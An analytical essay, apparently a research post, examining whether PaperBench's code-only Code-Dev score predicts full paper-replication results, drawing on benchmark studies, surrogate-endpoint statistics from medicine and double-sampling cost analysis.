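When a code score and a run disagree, the run may be the misleading one. A script that finishes proves little, and passing a set of tests proves more only if the tests can detect the likely mistakes. Such tests are hard to write. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, only 49.9% of the tests that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty one, compared with 64.6% for Claude Opus 5.

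Matching a published result doesn't prove that an agent faithfully replicated the experiment. The PaperBench judge doesn't see the source code when it grades results, so a simplified experiment could meet a requirement such as "the new method beats the baseline". The full test offers some protection against this because it grades the code separately.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. For each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, it set one result to reproduce and a tolerance before any agent started. A model then traced each reported number back to the run that produced it and checked whether the agent had used the right data and settings. The model's verdicts on whether an agent had reproduced the result agreed with human graders' verdicts at an F1 of 0.82.

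The four agents reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. On papers whose authors had released no code, the closest setting to PaperBench, they succeeded in 13 of 132. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these are not the best results possible in 2026.

In 68 of the failed attempts, the agent never launched an experiment, couldn't install the software or failed before producing a number. In another 84, it ran the wrong experiment or measured the wrong thing, such as a different released model. Nine more repeated a number already in the authors' files. A tester who checked only for a numerical result could have passed many attempts in the last two groups.

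A failed match can be misleading too, because code that deserves full marks from a reader can still fail a test of results. In 76 attempts, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody had reproduced the results by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault and how many came from random variation or different hardware.

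Details missing from the paper have the same effect. When Xiang and colleagues told models about details that the paper left out or described differently from the code, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate on *SciReplicate-Bench* rose from 22% to 47%. The other two models gained only four or five points. Some of DeepSeek-V3's failures without this information may have been reasonable implementations of what the paper said.

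Running an analysis correctly doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers studies in the social and behavioural sciences, agents could often complete complex analyses and fix failed runs, but they could not consistently judge correctly whether the original claim had replicated.

Errors in the execution results affect how to interpret a correlation with them. If some faithful code fails and some unfaithful code passes, even scores from a grader who read the code perfectly wouldn't correlate perfectly with the execution results. Combining the two checks is more reliable than using either alone. Kon and colleagues found that scores were much more stable when they counted an attempt only if its code both ran and suited the task than when they counted every run.

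### A large gap can go with a high correlation

Reports of a gap between reading and running often compare two averages, such as 79% for understanding and 23.5% for passing tests on *SciReplicate-Bench*. As with o1's two averages on PaperBench, a gap of this kind doesn't show whether the higher score can predict the lower one. In this invented example, readers give five agents the same scores on two benchmarks, but the test results differ:

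| Agent | Reading score, both benchmarks (%) | Tests passed, benchmark 1 (%) | Tests passed, benchmark 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 15 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 25 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| **Average** | **60** | **20** | **60** |

On benchmark 1, the average reading score is 40 points above the average test score, but the correlation is 1. On benchmark 2, the averages are equal but the correlation is 0, so the reading score does not help in choosing an agent.

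The real studies show why gaps are also hard to compare:

| Study | Agents | Average by reading (%) | Average by running (%) | Correlation (95% interval) | Best agent by reading ranks, by running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 8 | 79 | 24 | 0.00 (−0.70 to 0.71) | 8th |
| Yan and colleagues | 6 | 18 | 36 | 0.23 (−0.72 to 0.88) | 4th |
| Kon and colleagues | 7 | 20 | 18 | 0.59 (−0.30 to 0.93) | 1st |
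| Peng and colleagues | 6 | 20 | 25 | 0.85 (0.13 to 0.98) | 5th |

In two of the four studies, the average score is lower for reading the code than for running it. A semantic score of 20% and a test pass rate of 25% are on different scales, so this doesn't show that the code worked better than it looked. If the researchers raised every agent's score on one scale by the same amount, the gap would change but the correlation would not.

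The four correlations differ widely, but their intervals are wide enough that all of them include 0.5, and they should be somewhat wider still because several agents share a model. The studies therefore don't contradict one another, but they also don't establish how well scores from reading code predict whether it works. They do show that the agent with the best-looking code is often not the one whose code works best, at least when the leading agents have similar scores.

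All four correlations compare agents, so they can't confirm or contradict the 0.48 in PaperBench's footnote, which compares papers for a single agent. Calculating the equivalent figure for these benchmarks would require both scores for each task, but the papers report only averages for each agent. The teams must already have most of the task-level grades, since they calculated the averages from them. *SciReplicate-Bench* has 100 tasks and *ICAE-Bench* has 480, so publishing those grades would allow a far more precise estimate than PaperBench's 20 papers do.

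## Does the relation hold for systems built to raise the code score?

The footnote's correlation was measured on an agent that OpenAI built for the full test and then also ran on Code-Dev. Since then, developers have designed systems specifically to turn papers into code and have used the Code-Dev score to show how well they work. The highest reported average has risen from 43% to 93%. The correlation may not hold for these systems, because developers can raise a score without improving the outcome it is meant to predict.

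### How Code-Dev became a target

PaperCoder, from Seo and colleagues, writes a whole repository without running any of it. *AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PaperCoder averaged 45.1% on Code-Dev with o3-mini, slightly above o1's score with IterativeAgent. The paper's own system, also called AutoReproduce, searches the cited papers and their code for details that the target paper leaves out, and it reached 49.6% with o3-mini.

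AutoReproduce normally runs its code on small batches of data and fixes the errors. For Code-Dev, the team removed this debugging phase and had the system write code for every experiment, including the baseline methods. That was reasonable because Code-Dev is graded without running the code, but it means the score is for a different system from the one the team designed to produce working experiments.

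DeepCode and ReproAgent, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5, later reached 73.5% and 73.7%. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported the highest score, 93.0%, on a page about its own model, Qwen3.8-Max, averaged over three runs of up to 12 hours each. The model ran in BasicAgent, the simpler of OpenAI's two scaffolds, so the top score no longer comes from a system specialized in replicating papers.

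| System | Model | Judge | Code-Dev (%) | Full test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterativeAgent | o1 | o3-mini | 43.4 | 24.4 |
| PaperCoder | o3-mini | not given | 45.1 | – |
| AutoReproduce | o3-mini | not given | 49.6 | – |
| DeepCode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 73.5 | – |
| ReproAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 73.7 | – |
| ReproAgent | Gemini-3-Flash | not given | 39.7 | – |
| BasicAgent | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8 | – |
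| BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3 | – |
| BasicAgent | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8 | – |
| BasicAgent | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | – |
| BasicAgent | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 | – |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | – | 29.5 |
| AiScientist | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4 | – | 30.5 |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | GPT-5.4 | – | 33.7 |

The rows marked "not given" come from a table by Hu and colleagues, who don't name the judge for any of the systems, including their own. The last three rows are the full-test results that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026.

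No newer system has a published average on both tests, so we can't tell whether full scores have seen a similar rise to Code-Dev scores. Besides o1, only o3-mini may have both. Zhao and colleagues list Code-Dev scores for o3-mini of 6.4% with BasicAgent and 17.3% with IterativeAgent. On the full test, its code components were 5.1% and 16.4%, and its full scores were 2.6% and 8.5%. If the listed Code-Dev scores come from separate Code-Dev runs, they suggest that the code component is a fair substitute for the Code-Dev score, at least for weak agents.

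The full-test scores put an upper limit on the agents' code scores. Code carries about 55% of the weight, so Codex with GPT-5.5 can't have scored much above 54% on code, even if it earned all of its 29.5 points there. For AiScientist with GLM-5, the limit is about 61%. Yet Qwen reports a code score of 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly newer OpenAI model than the one in Codex. The newer model may be better, and an agent that doesn't have to run experiments can spend its time writing code. Claude Opus 4.6 may also be a more lenient judge than GPT-5.4. On other benchmarks, changing the judge has moved scores by up to about 11 points, less than a third of the gap between 54% and 90.5%, but nobody has published the effect on PaperBench.

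### Comparisons that mix the two scales

Qwen reports Code-Dev scores in a table row labeled "PaperBench" and mentions Code-Dev only in a note below the table. A reader who misses the note could compare Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0% with AiScientist's 33.7% and conclude that Qwen3.8-Max is almost three times as good at replicating papers.

Hu and colleagues mix full-test and code-only scores in one paper. Their main comparison gives BasicAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 19.8% on Code-Dev, but that is the mean of its full-test scores. A table in their appendix gives the agent's code score as 35.4%. They report that ReproAgent gains 53.9 points over BasicAgent. Using BasicAgent's code score instead reduces the gain to 38.3 points, and some of that must come from ReproAgent's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model than the one BasicAgent used.

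With Gemini-3-Flash, ReproAgent scored 39.7% on code and AiScientist scored 30.5% on the full test, but AiScientist may have written better code. A code score of 39.7% would contribute about 22 points to a full score. If AiScientist earned more than 22 of its 30.5 points from code, or about 72%, its code was better than ReproAgent's. AiScientist probably earned a smaller share of its points from code than o1, whose share was at least 90%, because AiScientist spends much of its time running experiments, but Chen and colleagues don't break down its score by requirement type.

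DeepCode's code score of 73.5% is about equal to that of the machine-learning PhDs in Starace and colleagues' study, whose best attempts averaged 72.4% on the code component. Their 41.4% average on the full test is not comparable, because that test also grades execution and results, for which DeepCode has no published score. Even the code scores are not fully comparable, since the human score covers three papers and DeepCode's covers 20, and the people also had to get their experiments working.

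### Do high code scores still match full scores paper by paper?

Per-paper scores allow a rough check on whether the newest code-only scores still indicate which papers agents can replicate. The table shows how two sets of Code-Dev scores, both obtained with Claude Sonnet 4.5, correlate with three sets of full scores across the 20 papers.

| Full-test agent | With DeepCode's Code-Dev scores | With ReproAgent's Code-Dev scores |
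|---|---|---|
| AiScientist, Gemini-3-Flash | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| AiScientist, GLM-5 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0.35 | −0.01 |

DeepCode's scores are about as informative as o1's were in the footnote, while ReproAgent's are barely informative about any of the three agents. These differences could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for each correlation extends roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on either side. The correlations also involve different models and different scaffolds, which should weaken them, but the estimate of 0.49 for Gemini-3-Flash kept the model the same.

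The two sets of Code-Dev scores don't agree well either. DeepCode and ReproAgent use the same model and have almost the same average, but their scores correlate at only 0.34 across papers. ReproAgent's scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Gemini-3-Flash correlate at −0.15. Its two worst papers with Gemini, BBox-Adapter (15.6%) and *What Will My Model Forget?* (16.8%), are among its three best with Claude (86.4% and 87.6%). On the full test, by contrast, papers that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for others.

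Random error probably explains part of this. ReproAgent attempted each paper once, whereas DeepCode's scores average three runs, and DeepCode's correlations are higher in every row. But the papers that are hard to code may also differ for a stronger model. If so, knowing how code scores and full scores varied between papers for a weak model would be of little use for a strong one, even if Code-Dev still ranked the models correctly.

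### Why the fitted line may fail now

The 2025 line was fitted to code scores much lower than today's. If o1's Code-Dev scores had a standard deviation of 11.6 points, as the footnote's figures imply, it scored between about 20% and 67% on most papers. Qwen3.8-Max's average is more than four standard deviations above o1's. Even if the relation were exactly linear, uncertainty about the slope would give a 95% interval of about 26% to 68% for the average full score at Qwen3.8-Max's average code score.

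The line's central prediction for Qwen3.8-Max, 47%, is too low for the same reason as its prediction for perfect code. If the model scored 93% on code in a full run, it would score about 51% overall even if every experiment failed, and about 96% if they all ran and matched the paper. Its Code-Dev result is compatible with any overall score in that range.

High scores also leave less room for differences between papers and between agents, which lowers the correlation even when the underlying relation stays the same. Suppose the slope and the scatter around the line don't change, but the standard deviation of the code scores shrinks to a fraction u of its earlier value. The new correlation is then

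r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

ReproAgent's scores with Claude have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so u is 9.1 / 11.6, or 0.78, and a correlation of 0.48 would fall to 0.39. An agent that averages 93% might have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which would reduce the correlation to 0.23. Judge errors also matter more when scores are this high. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct code, a perfect submission scores 95%. The difference between 90.5% and 93.0% may then reflect the layout of each model's code as much as its correctness.

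The remaining problem is that developers may select systems for the score itself, and luck accounts for a small part of the resulting gain. A developer who tries ten equally good versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest Code-Dev average will overestimate its score by about 1.2 points, if the standard error is 0.8 points, as it is for o1. This error is too small to explain a rise of 30 or 50 points, but it is six times ReproAgent's lead over DeepCode.

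The larger effect comes from what developers choose to build. ReproAgent never sees the rubric, but its list of coding obligations has a similar form, and it assigns each obligation to a file. Hu and colleagues explain that a repository built this way "keeps the baseline and ablation method registries that the rubric checks". In their excerpt from one repository, the code defines four baseline methods by name and gives all four the same settings. Any difference in how the baselines behave must come from code elsewhere in the repository, which a judge may not check after finding the four names.

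Developers aiming for a high Code-Dev score also have little reason to build features that help only once experiments are running. AiScientist's shared files record plans, failures and results for later work to build on. Removing these files lowered its full PaperBench score with GLM-5 by 6.4 points. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, removing them left the rate of valid submissions largely unchanged but cut the share of medals by 31.8 points. The files seem to help mainly in later rounds of testing and improvement, which Code-Dev doesn't require.

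Training could have the same effect as scaffold design. Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that future models might have memorized the original authors' code, most of which is online. Those repositories lack a reproduce.sh script and often don't cover the whole paper, so memorizing them would probably raise code scores more than execution scores. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a news report on the model's release, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed, so outsiders can't rule out memorization.

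Qwen3.8-Max may be unusually well suited to Code-Dev. In Qwen's own table, it leads the five models on Code-Dev but on none of the other 11 coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, which checks code by running tests, it scored 67.7% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%. This isn't evidence that Qwen trained for the test, since the model could be particularly good at following papers, or its style could earn higher scores from the judge. But the results suggest that a model can rank first on Code-Dev without being the best at writing code that works.

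### What medicine learned about stand-in measures

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. Trials that measure survival are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more irregular beats were more likely to die. A large randomized trial then found that patients taking either of two such drugs had fewer irregular beats but died more often than those taking a placebo. The correlation between irregular beats and death was real, but doctors could not infer from it how suppressing the beats with a drug would affect survival.

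In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a valid surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The treatment must affect both S and T, and S must predict T. The surrogate must also capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing their treatment should not help us predict the outcome any better. For Code-Dev, the treatment is a change to the agent, such as a new scaffold. A correlation such as 0.48 or 0.99 is evidence only about whether the surrogate predicts the outcome.

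Zhao and colleagues provide an example in which the last criterion clearly fails. Besides Code-Dev, they tested AutoReproduce on their own benchmark of 13 papers, for which they had rerun the reference code. One measure is an alignment score, for which o1 reads the generated code and compares it with the paper's key points and the reference code. The other is the performance gap, the relative difference between the results of the generated code and those of the reference code, which counts as 100% if the code doesn't run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they removed one part of the system at a time, or added diagrams from the paper:

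| Version of AutoReproduce | Alignment score | Performance gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.0 | 31.6 |
| With diagrams from the paper | 70.1 | 35.8 |
| Without final refinement | 65.8 | 36.4 |
| Without searching cited papers | 63.2 | 39.6 |
| Without its PDF conversion tool | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Without debugging or refinement | 68.3 | 88.8 |

Removing debugging and refinement together lowered the alignment score by less than two points but almost tripled the performance gap. Two versions can get nearly the same score from a reading of their code and produce very different results, depending on whether the system debugs that code. Without refinement in either version, adding debugging lowered the alignment score by 2.5 points and cut the performance gap from 88.8% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the alignment score would have removed debugging, the most useful part of the system,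 which is roughly what the team did for Code-Dev.

Each of these figures comes from one run per paper, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a change of 50 points in the performance gap is hard to attribute to chance. PaperCoder's results on the same benchmark support the point. With o3-mini, PaperCoder and AutoReproduce scored 90.4 and 90.9 when the judge compared their code with the paper alone, the study's closest measure to Code-Dev. Yet PaperCoder's code ran in only 18% of attempts, compared with 92% for AutoReproduce's. Zhao and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning system, which may have favoured AutoReproduce. But the result is compatible with Seo and colleagues' own tests of PaperCoder. Where its code failed, they got it running by changing 0.81% of the lines on average. Any one of these small faults can stop an experiment, even though they hardly affect a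 reader's overall judgement of the code.

Statisticians including Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs later separated two kinds of association. Individual-level association is whether patients with better surrogate measurements have better outcomes. Trial-level association is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The first can be perfect when the second is absent, as in this invented example of an agent before and after its developer tunes it for Code-Dev:

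| Paper | Before: code, execution (%) | After: code, execution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 10 | 60, 10 |
| 2 | 50, 15 | 70, 15 |
| 3 | 60, 20 | 80, 20 |
| 4 | 70, 25 | 90, 25 |

Within each version, code and execution scores correlate perfectly across papers, and an extra ten points on code go with an extra five on execution. But the 20-point gain on code brings no gain on execution, though the developer might have expected ten points from this pattern. The correlation across all eight attempts is still 0.75, so the pooled data would not reveal the problem. The footnote's 0.48 corresponds to an individual-level association, with papers in place of patients. A developer deciding whether to keep a change that raised the Code-Dev score needs a trial-level association.

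The medical analogy is imperfect because code is part of the PaperBench score, whereas an irregular heartbeat isn't part of the definition of death. To offset a ten-point gain on code, the combined score on execution and results would have to fall by about 12 points, and the agents of 2025 scored too low on those parts to lose that many. Better code was therefore almost certain to raise their full scores. A more demanding test is whether it also raises the score on execution and results.

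### Why better code might still be what replication needs

There are good reasons to expect the relation to hold. An agent can't run an experiment it hasn't written, and code scores may even become more informative as they approach 100%. In the earlier example of an experiment that needs ten independent components, all ten would be right in only about 5% of experiments at ReproAgent's average of 73.7%, compared with about 48% at Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0%. These percentages are only illustrative, because errors tend to cluster and judges make mistakes, but they show how a rise in code scores could bring a much larger rise in working experiments than the line from 2025 implies.

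Some systems with high Code-Dev scores also check that their code runs. Before submitting a repository, ReproAgent installs the required software, checks that files can be imported and runs short tests, with up to five rounds of repairs. Hu and colleagues are more worried about code that runs but doesn't follow the paper, and the Code-Dev judge can catch some of that. The general-purpose models in Qwen's table are also widely used for ordinary programming, where code has to work, so most of their gains on Code-Dev probably reflect real improvements in ability.

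Zhao and colleagues' results also support this side. Across the seven combinations of system and model on their benchmark, the alignment score correlates at 0.87 with how closely the results matched the reference (95% interval 0.34 to 0.98). Four of the seven are versions of AutoReproduce, which debugs its code, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between AutoReproduce and the other three. But three of the changes in the table above (to refinement, the search of cited papers and PDF conversion) worsened both measures, and larger losses on one came with larger losses on the other. Only removing debugging broke this pattern badly. A code-only score might therefore be a good guide to improvements in how an agent understands a paper but a poor guide to improvements in how it tests its work.

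### Measuring gains on both scores

To decide the question, we would need to compare how much a change to an agent raises its Code-Dev score with how much it raises its execution and results scores. The score breakdowns in Starace et al. (2025) allow four such comparisons, using the code component instead of the Code-Dev score.

| Change | Code (points) | Execution (points) | Result Match (points) | Full score (points) |
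|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | +11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +5.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | +23.8 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | −7.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −4.9 |
| o1 with IterativeAgent, 12 to 36 hours | −0.9 | +2.9 | +1.4 | +1.6 |

Changing the scaffold moved the full score about half as much as the code score, which is what their overlap alone would produce. Code and execution scores did not rise together in any of the four pairs. These agents were so bad at running experiments that the same changes might affect a current model quite differently, but the pairs provide no evidence that raising the code score also gets more experiments to work.

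A proper test would run a current agent on both the full test and Code-Dev before and after each of several changes, with the same papers, model and judge. Plotting the gains in the full score against the gains in Code-Dev would show which account is right. A slope of about 0.55 would mean that better code adds only code's own share of the full score. A steeper slope would mean that better code also gets more experiments to work, and a shallower one would mean that developers had raised the code score while making execution worse.

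Some of the data probably exist already. Chen and colleagues had one judge grade full runs of BasicAgent, IterativeAgent and AiScientist, each with Gemini-3-Flash and with GLM-5, as well as AiScientist without its shared files. Publishing those scores by requirement type would provide several paired changes without new runs. Hu and colleagues have released their code and experimental artifacts, including results for versions of ReproAgent that scored 14 and 18 points lower on Code-Dev. Running the repositories from all the versions and grading the outputs would show whether differences that large carry over to working experiments.

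Small effects would still be hard to detect, because o1's execution score had a standard error of 1.5 points over two runs. Comparing two equally variable agents would usually not reveal a difference under about four points. The most informative test would use changes that raise the Code-Dev score by ten or more points, with several runs of each.

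## What does the code-only test save, and when is it worth using?

A loose predictor can still be worth using if it is cheap enough. Starace and colleagues report that Code-Dev cuts the cost of grading by about 85%, from $66 a paper to $10 with o3-mini as the judge. In 2025, however, grading was a small part of the total cost, since running o1 with IterativeAgent for 12 hours cost about $400 a paper in model calls.

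| Cost of 20 papers, one run each | Full test | Code-Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's calls to o1 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Grading with o3-mini | $1,320 | $200 |
| **Total** | **$9,320** | **$4,200** |

Code-Dev cuts the total cost by 55%, but most of that saving assumes that its runs can be half as long. Starace and colleagues expected this because the agent has no experiments to wait for, but they did not measure it. If the runs took just as long, Code-Dev would cost $8,200 and save only 12%.

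These figures leave out the GPU, which was probably a small expense in 2025. At an illustrative $1 an hour, 20 sessions of 12 hours add $240 and raise the saving to 56%. Executing the finished submissions cost less, since the agents' short scripts took under two hours for all 20 papers. A group with no GPU may be able to run only Code-Dev.

### Grading became the larger cost

By April 2026, grading could cost more than running the agents. Chen and colleagues paid about $832 to grade 20 papers in full with GPT-5.4, while the agents cost between $4.90 and $54.90 a paper. AiScientist with GLM-5 cost $12.20 a paper, which brought a complete evaluation to about $1,076. Grading made up 77% of that total, compared with 14% in 2025.

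An 85% cut in grading costs is therefore worth much more now. If that cut also holds for GPT-5.4, and code-only runs cost half as much, Code-Dev would cost about $247 for the same agent, a saving of 77%. Nobody has checked either condition. The 85% figure is also hard to extrapolate, because Code-Dev removes only 56% of the leaves and Starace and colleagues don't explain why the cost falls by more than that.

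On these assumptions, the full test costs 2.9 to 5.3 times as much as Code-Dev for the agents that Chen and colleagues ran, compared with 2.2 times for o1 in 2025. Including GPU time could widen the gap. Each agent had an H20 GPU for up to 24 hours per paper, but the reported costs are so low that they probably cover only model calls. At an illustrative $2 an hour, 20 full-length sessions would add $960, and the full test would cost about eight times as much as Code-Dev for AiScientist with GLM-5.

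### When do cheap scores on many papers beat full scores on a few?

Double sampling is a standard statistical method for combining a cheap measurement with an expensive one in surveys. Clason and Southward (1992), in *A Comparison of Double Sampling Regression Estimators*, tested versions of it in simulations based on surveys of pasture in Niger. A surveyor can estimate the weight of the plants on many plots by eye, then clip and weigh the plants on a few. The surveyor uses the weighed plots to work out how the estimates relate to the true weights, then corrects the average of all the estimates accordingly.

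For PaperBench, the code-only score x is the estimate by eye and the full score y is the weighing. Suppose a developer wants an agent's average full score over a large population of papers. The agent attempts n′ papers on Code-Dev, and n of those, chosen at random, on the full test as well. The regression estimate of the average full score is

ȳ + b(x̄′ − x̄)

where ȳ and x̄ are averages over the n papers with both scores, x̄′ is the average code-only score over all n′ papers, and b is the slope of the fitted line. If the n papers happened to have easier code than the rest, the second term lowers the estimate to allow for it. In large samples its variance is approximately

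σ² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/n′]

where σ² is the variance of full scores between papers and r is the between-paper correlation. Let a full score cost C and a code-only score cost c, so that the total is nC + n′c. The split that minimizes the variance for a budget B gives

σ² × (√(C(1 − r²)) + r√c)² / B

Spending the whole budget on full scores buys B/C of them, with a variance of σ²C/B. Double sampling is better only if √(C(1 − r²)) + r√c is less than √C, which rearranges to

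C/c > (1 + √(1 − r²))² / r²

If Code-Dev and full scores correlate at r = 0.48, spending part of a fixed budget on Code-Dev runs improves the estimate of an agent's average full score only when a full run costs more than 15.3 times as much as a Code-Dev run. In 2025 it cost 2.2 times as much, so a developer who wanted to know o1's average full score should have spent the whole budget on full runs.

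| Between-paper correlation | Full test must cost at least | Most that free code-only scores could save | Fewest full scores for any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42 times as much | 9% | 14 |
| 0.48 | 15 times | 23% | 7 |
| 0.6 | 9 times | 36% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 6 times | 49% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4 times | 64% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 times | 81% | 4 |

Whether double sampling is worthwhile depends heavily on the correlation r, which the footnote puts only between 0.05 and 0.76. The condition is r > 2√k/(1 + k), where k is the cost ratio. At 2025 costs, r had to exceed 0.93. At AiScientist's costs with GLM-5, the threshold is 0.78, or about 0.62 with the GPU included, so double sampling could now be worthwhile if the true correlation is near the top of the interval. At a correlation of 0.48, the gain would be modest, as the third column shows. Even if Code-Dev were free, it would replace less than a quarter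 of the full scores at that correlation.

The case for double sampling is even weaker because the formula assumes a large supply of papers and PaperBench has only 20. At 2025 prices, about $8,860 would buy either code-only scores on all 20 papers plus full scores on ten, or full scores alone on 19. With o1's spread of scores, the standard error from leaving some papers without a full score would be 2.1 points for the first option and 0.6 points for the second.

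A developer could lower the break-even ratio by reusing the code component of each full run as that paper's code-only score, which saves a separate Code-Dev run. The ratio then falls to 1/r², or 4.3 at a correlation of 0.48. AiScientist's costs only just reach that ratio, so the gain is still close to zero. Reuse also requires the agent to write equally good code in full and Code-Dev runs. If it writes better code when it doesn't have to run experiments, the estimate will be too high by about half a point for every point of difference.

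### The same idea in AI evaluation

Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method from machine learning, combines a few trusted labels with many cheap ones from a model. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between trusted and cheap scores to the average cheap score, which amounts to fixing b at 1. On PaperBench, this correction would add more noise than the code scores remove, even if they cost nothing. The difference between o1's full and code-only scores has a variance of about 132 squared points (using the spread implied by the footnote), compared with 119 for the full scores alone.

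A later version, PPI++, estimates the weight on the cheap scores from the data. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, note that it is equivalent to a regression estimator from survey sampling, and they calculate how many trusted labels it needs to improve on using those labels alone. For normally distributed data and an unlimited supply of cheap scores, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. The last column of the table uses this formula. A correlation of 0.48 requires seven full scores, or 14 with cross-fitting, a safer procedure that estimates the weight on one half of the data and applies it to the other half. If the true correlation is 0.3, cross-fitting needs 28, more papers than PaperBench has. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that PPI++ can do worse than the trusted labels alone when those labels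 are scarce.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for what share of items should get the expensive rating. It is more lenient than the rule above. At r = 0.48, with Code-Dev scores converted by a fitted line, it recommends skipping some full runs once the full test costs 3.3 times as much as the code-only test. It would still have recommended a full run on every paper in 2025. The rule also assumes that the developer pays for a cheap rating on every item regardless, so it can't show whether the cheap ratings are worth buying.

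They also show that buying expensive ratings where the cheap rater is most likely to be wrong can save more than buying them at random. On PaperBench, the code-only test might be most likely to be wrong on papers whose rubrics give little weight to code. Estimating the benefit would require paired code-only and full scores for each paper.

All these methods need pairs from the agent under test. The line in the footnote describes o1, and applying it to another agent without any full runs would bring back the errors that double sampling is meant to correct.

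### Cheaper ways to run the full test

Code-Dev isn't the only way to save money, and some of the alternatives keep the execution and results requirements.

| Option, for one evaluation | o1 with IterativeAgent, 2025 | AiScientist with GLM-5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full test, 20 papers | $9,320 | $1,076 |
| Code-Dev, runs of the same length | $8,200 | $369 |
| Code-Dev, runs of half the length | $4,200 | $247 |
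| Full test, ten papers | $4,660 | $538 |
| Full test, collapsed grading | $8,132 | $327 |
| Full test, one-hour runs | $1,987 | – |

(The figures exclude GPUs. The 2026 figures for Code-Dev and collapsed grading apply savings that Starace and colleagues found with o3-mini, and the one-hour figure assumes that cost is proportional to time.)

The simplest way to save money is to run the full test on fewer papers. In 2025, the full test on nine papers cost as much as Code-Dev on all 20. Nine randomly chosen papers would have estimated o1's 20-paper average with a standard error of 2.7 points. They would also usually rank two agents correctly. In Chen and colleagues' results, AiScientist with GLM-5 leads Codex with GPT-5.5 by an average of 4.3 points, and the gap has a standard deviation of 9.9 points across papers. By a normal approximation, nine random papers would reproduce that order about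 96% of the time, and five papers about 87%.

Studies of other benchmarks also suggest that a subset of tasks can preserve rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that ranking models on 15 tasks from each benchmark gave a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, at an estimated 82% lower cost. Those figures combine several benchmarks, so they are better evidence for subsets in general than for a subset of 15 papers. Matching the full ranking also doesn't show that the ranking is valid. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that when scaffolds change or time passes, a subset of tasks predicts rankings more reliably than it predicts scores.

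*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends keeping tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts passed, because tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails do little to distinguish agents. PaperBench gives partial credit instead of passes, but two of its papers look like candidates for removal. None of the seven agents that Chen and colleagues tested scored above 11% on the paper about fine-tuning reinforcement learning models or on RICE. But dropping these papers would hide the progress of the first agent to succeed on them. Choosing papers at random avoids having to judge which to drop, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple random sampling remained a strong baseline, particularly for previously untested systems.

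Very small subsets are risky because one paper can dominate the average. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* used only five papers, kept the best of three attempts, and lists the benchmark's cost and high variance as limitations. Its knowledge base of code from related papers raised the average Code-Dev score of o3-mini with BasicAgent by 6.7 points, but one paper gained 24.3 points and the other four gained an average of 2.3. Taking the best attempt also inflates scores, by about six points if runs vary as much as o1's did on the full test.

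In theory, shorter runs save more than Code-Dev did in 2025. Most of o1's progress on the full test came in the first hour, so one-hour runs might have given similar scores for $1,987. But a short time limit favours agents that start fast. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, Chen and colleagues found that Codex improved quickly in the first few hours and then levelled off, while AiScientist started slowly and overtook it. Stopping early would have ranked them in the wrong order. The human experts in Starace and colleagues' study also trailed o1 at first and passed it only after 24 hours.

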